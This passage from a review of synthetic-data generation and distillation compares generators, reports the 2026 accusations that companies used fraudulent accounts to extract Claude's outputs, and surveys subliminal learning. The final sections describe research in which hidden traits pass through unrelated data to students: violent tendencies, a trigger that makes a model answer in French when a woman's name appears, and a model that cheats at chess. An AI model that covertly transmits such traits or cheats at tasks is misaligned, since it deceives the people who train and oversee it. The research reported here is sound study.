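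Filtering is harder to trust in a language that few models know well. Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *LuxIT*, had DeepSeek-R1 write instruction data in Luxembourgish, and an LLM judge accepted 92.6 percent of it. Three native speakers who checked 100 examples accepted only 69 percent. The judge rated the quality of the language about as strictly as they did but overrated the examples' helpfulness. The native speakers also disagreed on many ratings. Training on the filtered data still improved 12 of 14 student models on Luxembourgish language exams, and the average gain across all 14 was 5.4 percentage points. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 for its proficiency in Luxembourgish and did not test other generators.

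### When the student beats its generator

A large model may be more useful for writing examples in a low-resource language than for doing the task itself. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write examples for classification tasks in the same 11 languages. As few as 50 of these examples were often enough for smaller models to outperform Llama 3 70B on the tasks.

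Fine-tuned XLM-R had the largest advantage over the generator in languages where the generator had probably been trained on the least text. It was on average 13 percentage points more accurate in the low-resource languages and 5 to 6 points more accurate in English and German. It was no more accurate than the generator at classifying text as positive or negative, a task common in training data.

The comparison favors the smaller models because Llama 3 70B saw ten human-written examples per category when it wrote their training data, but none when it did the classification itself. For the task with ten categories, the smaller models therefore benefited indirectly from 100 human-written examples. A fairer test would have given Llama 3 70B the same examples when it did the classification.

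The generated data also stopped helping sooner than human data did. Pecher and colleagues found that the two were about equally useful for fine-tuning with up to 100 examples. With 400, models trained on human data were up to 10 points more accurate in low- and medium-resource languages. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated examples, and they had taken no special steps to make those examples more varied.

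## Are proprietary generators better than open-weight ones, and may their outputs be used?

Proprietary models are not consistently better generators than open-weight ones. Open-weight models clearly beat GPT-4 in one comparison, GPT-4o probably beat two open-weight models in another, and open-weight models differ widely among themselves. Proprietary and open-weight models differ more clearly in the rules on using their outputs. Owners of proprietary models generally forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, and in 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

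### GPT-4 against six open-weight models

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with six open-weight generators, using 100,000 instructions from existing collections, some written by people and some by models. They trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B on each generator's responses. The table shows the trained models' win rates on the two chat benchmarks and the researchers' usual average.

| Generator | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average |
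|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% | 19.2% | 13.1% | 16.2 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 13.7% | 16.1% | 13.7% | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 13.3% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 10.6% | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 8.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.7% | 10.6% | 6.7% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 5.7 |

The researchers suspect that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter responses, which the judges rate lower. This seems to be only a small part of the reason. In their own results on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length narrows the gap between GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B from 15.3 to 12.6 points but widens the gap between GPT-4 and Gemma-2-9b from 8.0 to 9.5. Short responses might also have hurt the student during training by giving it fewer tokens to learn from, and correcting the judge's scores would not remove that effect.

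The proprietary generator may also have done worse because it was older. The researchers list it as "GPT-4 & GPT-4 Turbo", a line of models that began in March 2023, while the open-weight generators came out between April and September 2024. The result therefore shows that good open-weight models had overtaken an older proprietary one, at least for this student and these benchmarks.

AgoraBench seems to contradict this, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were its best generators overall. But its only open-weight generators were Llama 3.1 models, and Llama models also did worse than Qwen and Gemma models in Xu and colleagues' test. How proprietary generators compare with open-weight ones can depend heavily on which open-weight models researchers include.

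### New answers to old questions

Ma and colleagues took their English instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 models, including versions of GPT and Claude. They discarded the original responses and had open-weight models write new ones. To test whether this helped, they also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the original responses.

| Responses to the users' instructions | Student's MT-Bench score |
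|---|---|
| Original, chosen at random | 4.10 |
| Original, best according to Gemma-2-27B | 4.15 |
| New, from Gemma-2-27B | 6.40 |
| New, from Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

The gain of more than two points is very large for this benchmark, but it isn't evidence that open-weight models are inherently better generators. The 25 original models also included open-weight ones, and their responses date from mid-2023, about a year before the new generators came out. The researchers attribute the gain to a year of progress in open-weight models.

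A Japanese comparison has similar problems. All five student models scored higher when trained on the open-weight models' responses than on GPT-4's Ja-Self-Instruct data set. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 3.85 with Ja-Self-Instruct, more than a point below its score with either open-weight model's responses. However, Ja-Self-Instruct had only 52,000 examples, while the other sets had about 450,000 each, and GPT-4 had written its instructions as well as its responses.

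The source of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice between the two open-weight generators. The researchers compared their data, built on human-written instructions, with Magpie sets of the same size from the same generators, built on model-written ones. With 49,052 examples from Llama-3.1-405B, the student scored 6.20 when trained on the human-written instructions and 5.61 when trained on Magpie's. With 200,000 examples from Gemma-2-27B, it scored 6.50 and 5.82. These gaps of 0.6 to 0.7 points are larger than the 0.4-point gap between Llama and Gemma in the table. A developer with access to real users' questions may therefore gain more from using them than from switching generators.

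### How much open-weight generators differ

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) built the largest collection of this kind. It contains more than a million conversations from each of 54 open-weight models, which have 0.5 to 104 billion parameters. The conversations began with real users' prompts. Feuer and Hegde then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six generators and tested it on nine benchmarks. The table shows four of the benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge.

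| Generator | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0% | 6.86 | 37% | 30% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (52B) | 25.1% | 6.05 | 26% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 6.23 | 34% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1% | 6.26 | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3% | 6.03 | 29% | 30% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4% | 6.05 | 28% | 32% |

The researchers conclude that no generator dominates, and they point out that a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters was the best generator on three of the nine benchmarks. Two of those wins are within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B led Qwen2.5-72B by one point on IFEval, and Qwen2-7B led it by two on a reasoning test, but the margin on each is about four points. Only Llama-3.1-8B's lead over Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro exceeds the margin, which is about one point there. Qwen2.5-72B was far ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and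 also led on MT-Bench and mathematics. It was the best all-round choice among the six, and it had also come first in Xu and colleagues' test of GPT-4.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 span nearly 28 points, and the largest model finished last. The generators' own scores would not have predicted this. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were almost tied on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, but the students trained on their data were 16 points apart. On six benchmarks, the better of these two generators produced the better student only half the time, no better than chance.

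Feuer and Hegde also found no benefit from mixing generators. Students trained on blended responses scored about the average of students trained on each generator separately. They therefore advise developers to look for one good generator instead of combining many. PerSyn did gain from using several generators, but it chose a generator for each prompt, whereas a blend assigns them without regard to the prompt.

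The study includes one comparison with proprietary models, using conversations from WildChat. OpenAI models wrote the original responses, about three-quarters of which came from versions of GPT-3.5. When the researchers increased the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations, students trained on the original responses soon stopped improving much, while students trained on responses from the other three generators in that test continued to improve. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, so this result is weak evidence about newer proprietary models.

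### A medical task where GPT-4o did better

Open-weight models did less well in Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025), in *MedSynth*, a study of medical dialogues. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 10,035 pairs, each consisting of a doctor's note and a conversation with a patient that could have led to it. The generator plays six roles in turn:

1. One role invents a case for a given disease.
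2. Another checks whether the case is accurate, plausible and different from earlier ones, and sends it back with comments if it is not.
3. A third writes the note in a standard medical format.
4. A fourth moves any misplaced information to the right part of the note.
5. A fifth turns the note into a conversation.
6. The last makes the conversation more natural and checks that it covers everything in the note.

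To compare generators, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B and then Qwen2.5-32B play all six roles. Each model wrote 246 pairs of conversations and notes for the same diseases. The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also trained on 67 pairs from Aci-Bench, a set of consultations acted out by people. The student had two separate tasks, writing a note from a conversation and writing a conversation from a note.

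A jury of three language models compared the outputs of students trained on each generator's data with those of students trained on other data sets. It never compared GPT-4o's student directly with the two open-weight models' students. One of the other data sets was PriMock57, which contains 57 consultations acted out by doctors and volunteers. For this comparison, the researchers cut the generated data to the same size. The table shows how often the jury preferred the student trained on generated data to the one trained on PriMock57. It also shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an output shares with a reference text, for students trained on all 246 pairs.

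| Generator | Notes, jury preference | Notes, ROUGE-1 | Conversations, jury preference | Conversations, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 0.58 | 57.5% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.5% | 0.57 | 40.0% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.5% | 0.54 | 55.0% | 0.47 |

Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues conclude that the method works best with GPT-4o. The jury's preferences support this only weakly, because they appear to rest on just 40 test cases. With 40 cases, 57.5 percent is 23 wins and 47.5 percent is 19, and each percentage has a standard error of about eight points. The jury also included GPT-4o itself. In another comparison, the jury preferred the student trained on GPT-4o's data 60 percent of the time, while a majority vote of three medical professionals split the same 40 cases evenly.

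The ROUGE scores are better evidence because they come from a direct comparison of the three generators with the same amount of data. The differences are small for notes, but for conversations GPT-4o leads by 0.08 to 0.10. Assuming 40 test cases, that lead is about three to four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The setup might explain part of the lead. The researchers developed their prompts with GPT-4o, and another model might need different ones. They also report compressing their models to 4 bits per parameter to fit on a single graphics processor. This seems to include the two open-weight generators, and if so, the compression may have made their writing worse.

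### Newer proprietary models

Experiments with more recent models also show no general advantage for proprietary generators. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the best solvers in the two agent studies described earlier but the worst generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a much better generator than o4-mini for Rust proofs, which shows the value of a generator that can do the task. Both models are proprietary, so the comparison doesn't show that proprietary generators are better.

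According to Lambert, who has helped build Ai2's open Olmo models, these results match developers' experience. Lambert says that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models as generators, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often best. One explanation Lambert suggests is that open-weight models are easier to learn from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

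### Price, fixed versions and hidden reasoning

Generating data with an open-weight model can cost very little per example. Feuer and Hegde used about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours for all 54 generators. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the whole collection would cost about $30,000, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. MedSynth's GPT-4o pairs cost about 45 cents each, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because each MedSynth pair passed through six roles and some cases needed several attempts.

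Developers sometimes pay a hosting company to run open-weight models. Ma and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-405B but ran Gemma-2-27B themselves on one H100. The choice of model also affects the cost considerably. In Feuer and Hegde's setup, the fastest generator, Llama-2-7B, processed more than 10 times as many tokens per second as the slowest, Qwen2.5-72B.

An open-weight model doesn't change once downloaded, so other researchers can use the saved files to repeat an experiment or add to a data set years later. With a proprietary model, they can do this only if its owner keeps the same version available. WildChat's original responses came from six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so extending that data in the same style would require all six. Reproducing data from an open-weight model can also require running it in the same form. Feuer and Hegde compressed their largest generators, which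 could produce slightly different text from the full versions.

Owners of proprietary models also reveal less about how a response was produced. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), an essay by Lambert on the site Interconnects, says that OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning traces by default. Google showed Gemini's traces at first but soon hid them, probably for fear of distillation. A developer who wants to train a student on full reasoning traces therefore has a practical reason to choose an open-weight generator, even if a proprietary model is better. Running the generator also lets the developer count every token it generates, including reasoning tokens, and save the probabilities of the tokens it did not choose.

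### What licences and terms of use allow

Some open-weight models have licences that restrict what people may do with their outputs. Ma and colleagues chose their generators partly so that they could publish the data under permissive terms. Feuer and Hegde released WildChat-50M under a licence that forbids certain uses, and warn that the individual models' licences may add further restrictions. A developer who mixes data from many open-weight models therefore has to check each model's licence.

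According to *The distillation panic* (2026), another of Lambert's essays on Interconnects, the terms of service that customers accept for Claude and GPT generally forbid using these proprietary models to create competing language model products. Ma and colleagues avoided proprietary generators for this reason, and they also consider existing data sets from such models restricted.

Companies have rarely enforced the rule. Lambert says that academics and open-source developers worried about it in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded in 2024 and that no company has acted against a smaller developer. Before the accusations against Chinese companies, Lambert knew of only one prominent case in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts.

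Training on a rival's outputs is also common in the United States. Ai2 trained its Olmo models partly on data from proprietary models. During the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk first replied that AI companies generally distill each other, then answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes or no.

It can also be hard to say what counts as distillation. In one of Lambert's examples, a developer uses GPT's outputs to train a small model that converts PDF files to clean text. The developer then runs that model on a huge number of documents and trains a new language model on the results. The new model isn't trained directly on GPT's outputs, but those outputs helped to produce its training data. Lambert leaves open whether this is distillation from GPT.

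### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, as Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic says the companies broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China.

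| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic says that it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic bases its accusations on account data, technical records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post summarizes this evidence but does not include the records, so readers can't check them.

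Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, which developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to competitors using it without permission. It also argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that distillation weakens US controls on exports of advanced chips by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has political and commercial reasons to emphasize the danger.

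Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, against Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a June 10 letter from Anthropic to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee. The letter said that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is nearly twice the number alleged against the three companies in February. Anthropic called it the largest known distillation attack on the company.

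Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is widely used across the industry. He also said that the accusations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance and aimed to hold back China's progress.

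Lambert agrees that companies should be able to stop people from extracting information the companies meant to hide, such as reasoning traces, but would call this abuse or jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its restrictions) rather than a "distillation attack." That term could give a bad name to distillation, which academics and small companies depend on. By May 2026, a bill against such practices had passed a congressional committee, an executive order had called for action, and members of Congress were questioning US companies that build on Chinese models.

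The dispute could therefore affect developers who never use a proprietary generator. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, including some from companies that Anthropic has accused of training on Claude's outputs. If those companies did so, their models may pass on some of what they learned from Claude to any model trained on data they generate. Lambert fears that lawmakers could make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the United States, and says that replacing them would take at least six months.

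### How much do Chinese companies gain from Claude's outputs?

Anthropic says that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert thinks the benefit is real but much smaller, and begins with the amounts of data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have more than a negligible effect on a major model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's are a different matter. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives

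$$16.4 \text{ million} \times (10{,}000 \text{ to } 25{,}000) \approx 160 \text{ to } 410 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or roughly the 150 to 400 billion that Lambert reports. The SFT data for Olmo 3 contained about 20 billion tokens, so this is 8 to 20 times as much, and Lambert accepts that it could noticeably improve a model's post-training. The estimate depends on the assumed length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not publish.

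A company that has the data must still work out how to use it, because researchers have often found that a particular generator's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance, and in that stage a model has to learn mostly from its own attempts. Claude could grade those attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used it this way. Lambert doubts that this happens on a large scale, because it would be expensive and such grading is unreliable.

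Lambert expects distillation to help most when a company enters a field where its rivals are far ahead. Examples from a stronger model can then give the student a start that further training can build on. The Rust experiment fits this view. In February, Lambert thought that Claude was similarly far ahead in its skill as an agent, but that other models would soon catch up.

Others also doubt that Chinese companies depend on the outputs of American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from the best models teaches a model the beginnings of reasoning efficiently but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would set some companies back temporarily. Independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies have valuable data of their own, such as ByteDance's videos.

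In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take the opposite view. They list distillation, along with smuggled chips and espionage, among several ways Chinese companies benefit from the United States. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly significant and it would be relatively easy to reduce.

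The public experiments can't settle this disagreement. They show that a strong proprietary generator may be no better than an open-weight one, which supports Lambert's doubts. But they used far fewer examples from proprietary generators than the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax alone allegedly collected, and their training was much simpler. A convincing test would require training the same large model with and without Claude's outputs, and only a company that holds such data could run it.

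## What does a student inherit from its generator besides skill?

A student can pick up its generator's tone, usual response length and attitude to risk along with any skill. Much of this is visible in the training data, but in experiments on "subliminal learning," students also acquired preferences that were never mentioned in the data, mostly when student and generator had started as the same model.

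### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating it, as many developers hoped in early 2023. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, the students did no better than their base models, and more data didn't help.

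The extra data made the students sound more like ChatGPT. The last column compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its answers to the same prompts.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
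| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

This style misled the raters. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a conclusion, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without the expertise or time to check such an answer could easily prefer it for its confident tone. A GPT-4 judge showed the same trends as the crowd workers.

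LLaMA 13B answered factual questions better after fine-tuning on short questions and answers than after fine-tuning on conversations. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 of these short pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge found in Wikipedia. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on the test before fine-tuning, 15 after fine-tuning on the conversations and 27 after fine-tuning on the short pairs. ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the difference between the two fine-tuned models may come from format, because the test gives credit only for an exact short answer and conversations teach a model to write long ones.

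Later work limits how far the 2023 result applies. The 2023 study's largest data set was less than a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's SFT data. Students have also made large gains on tests where tone can't help, such as the Rust proofs described earlier. Writing such proofs is a targeted task, so the Rust gains fit the 2023 finding that a specific skill is easier to copy than broad knowledge.

### Length, bias and toxicity

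*LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) measured other inherited habits. The researchers had LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They trained both models and LLaMA 2 13B on each set of answers, then compared each student with the same model before this training.

General benchmark scores changed little, but other properties changed a lot, and not always toward the generator's. LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral each gave answers more than twice as long after training on the other's answers. If each student had moved toward its generator, one of them should have become briefer. LLaMA 2 13B's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9 percent after training on the 7B version's answers, while its scores for other kinds of bias mostly fell.

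Toxicity rose by at least 8 percent in five of the six combinations. The researchers suggest that the students lost some of their safety training, which can happen even with harmless data. If so, the increase came from the extra training rather than the generator. Gudibande and colleagues' students became less toxic because they learned to refuse as ChatGPT did, but they had started from base models with no safety training to lose.

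Shimabucoro and colleagues also tried to steer these properties by choosing which answers to train on. LLaMA 2 7B wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a program kept the longest, the least toxic or the one with the most varied vocabulary, depending on the goal. The table compares students trained on these answers with students trained on randomly chosen ones.

| Student | Property | Before training | Random answers | Selected answers |
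|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Length in tokens | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Variety of vocabulary | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length in tokens | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Variety of vocabulary | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

Selecting which answers to train on worked best for reducing toxicity. It added little to the length of Mixtral's answers, since training on randomly chosen answers produced 142 of the 165 extra tokens. The less toxic models should also be tested for usefulness, because one of the paper's examples of a less toxic answer is a refusal.

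Agents can inherit working habits too. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a coding model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs used the same kinds of action as Claude but relied more on a few of them. Its successful runs resembled Claude's only slightly more than its failed runs did.

### Judges that favor their own students

An inherited style can also distort evaluation if the judge favors it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two base models on each set of answers. They then had the three generators judge the students against each other.

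The researchers measure the bias by comparing a student's win rate under its own generator, $W_{\text{own}}$, with its win rate under the other student's generator, $W_{\text{other}}$:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}, \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The preference leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60 percent of the time when its own generator is the judge and 40 percent when the other generator is, the score is 20 percent. The table shows the scores averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

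| Generators that also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large whenever Gemini is one of the two judges and almost absent otherwise, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama judge answers similarly. It also weakens as the judge and generator become less closely related. With the Mistral students, the bias score fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8 percent when they were older models from the same companies.

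This affects the earlier comparisons of generators, because AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. GPT-4o's strong results as a generator of chat data in AgoraBench may be partly due to that judge. But the effect has limits, since GPT-4 ranked last as a generator in Xu and colleagues' comparison on the same benchmark.

Style seems to be a major cause. When a separate model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students. However, a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three generators a student had learned from 82 percent of the time.

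Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced its bias the most. On comparisons that people had labeled, it cut a measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the prompt didn't help. A developer can also use an unrelated judge or tests with checkable answers. The bias was smallest on mathematical questions.

### The subliminal learning experiment

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a generator could pass on a trait through data that seemed to have nothing to do with it. Their paper later appeared in *Nature*. The basic experiment works as follows:

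1. The researchers give a chat model a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the generator.
2. The generator continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same chat model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. This is the student.
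5. They ask the student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

A control student trains in the same way on numbers that the chat model generated without the owl prompt. If only the first student starts to favor owls, learning to continue number lists can't be the cause. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and with code and reasoning traces as well as numbers. Students also inherited harmful traits. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), a Live Science report, describes models that picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

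The GPT-4.1 experiments can no longer be repeated, because OpenAI has withdrawn the training service they used. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, training each student on 10,000 filtered lists and repeating the training with five random seeds. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended the experiment to actors and politicians, where some effects were large. The student of a generator prompted to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student.

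The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, training on numbers from a generator with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely than the control to name that animal. The effect was also generally weaker when the generators wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving generator's number lists from control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5. If the trait is in the numbers at all, it must therefore lie in small differences spread over many lists.

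### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the generator and student start with the same parameters, and acquiring a trait changes the generator's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose entries give how much each output changes with each parameter. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$.

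If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. In this simplified version, the student's movement in the direction of the generator's change is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so this step never moves the student away from the generator. It moves the student closer whenever the trait has affected the outputs, whatever their subject. For example, the change that makes a model like owls also makes it slightly more likely to write certain numbers. If a copy of the original model learns to write those numbers, it undergoes part of the same change and so begins to like owls too. In a different model, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

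*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows this without language, in a small image classifier. The generator learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has a few spare outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same initial parameters as the generator learns to copy only these spare outputs, using only images of random noise. The student acquires some of the generator's ability to recognize digits, even though its training includes no digits or labels.

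The theorem doesn't guarantee that a real student will acquire the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the first step, near the shared starting point, and training takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested the image classifier over a full training run and found that later steps also tend to move the student toward the generator. The theorem also assumes that the generator's parameters have changed, but many of the language-model experiments changed only its prompt.

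Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a trait set by a prompt passes to the student. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Training on the generator's number lists shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the generator before it wrote the data, the trait almost completely failed to pass on. They could also predict which animal preferences would pass on by checking whether steering made the generator name the animal. Steering Qwen toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make it name them, and its students didn't learn to prefer them.

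This also suggests why a trait doesn't easily pass between different models. Steering OLMo 3 toward an animal or emotion made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the matching prompt, so training OLMo on those numbers would not push it toward that animal or emotion. In Cloud and colleagues' original work, the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Other experiments also suggest that the associations are specific to each model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used truly random numbers with no generator and changed a model's favorite animal just by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training loss. The numbers that worked differed between models and even between training runs. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers in a generator's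 responses destroys the signal.

### How easily the effect disappears

Most of the experiments with open-weight models use LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the model's original parameters unchanged and learning a small set of additions to them. The rank of the LoRA sets how large these additions can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the parameters were trained. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA.

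The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under its default prompt on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the same prompt but in 13 percent with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was about 9 percent. A developer could miss an inherited trait by testing the student under a different prompt from the one used in training.

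Training data may carry a generator's trait even when the student trained on it doesn't show that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately reconstructed a generator's hidden prompt from data that had hardly changed the Llama 3 students trained on it. Students trained on the same data with a different method might have picked up the trait.

Traits can also weaken without disappearing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed one harmless trait through a chain of students, each of which started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from the one before. An internal measure of the trait dropped sharply in the first student but declined slowly over the next nine. If the trend continued, the measure after 30 generations would still be about half of what it was in the original generator.

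### Can more than a preference pass on?

A love of owls is a simple trait that a short prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on more complex traits, again using unrelated data and a student that started as the same model as the generator. In the table, "probabilities" means that the student learned from the generator's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, not just from the text.

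| What the generator had learned | Student learned from | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Text | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| The outputs of a random neural network | Probabilities | R² of 0.38 | R² of 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Probabilities | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
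| Cheating at chess against a computer | Probabilities | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

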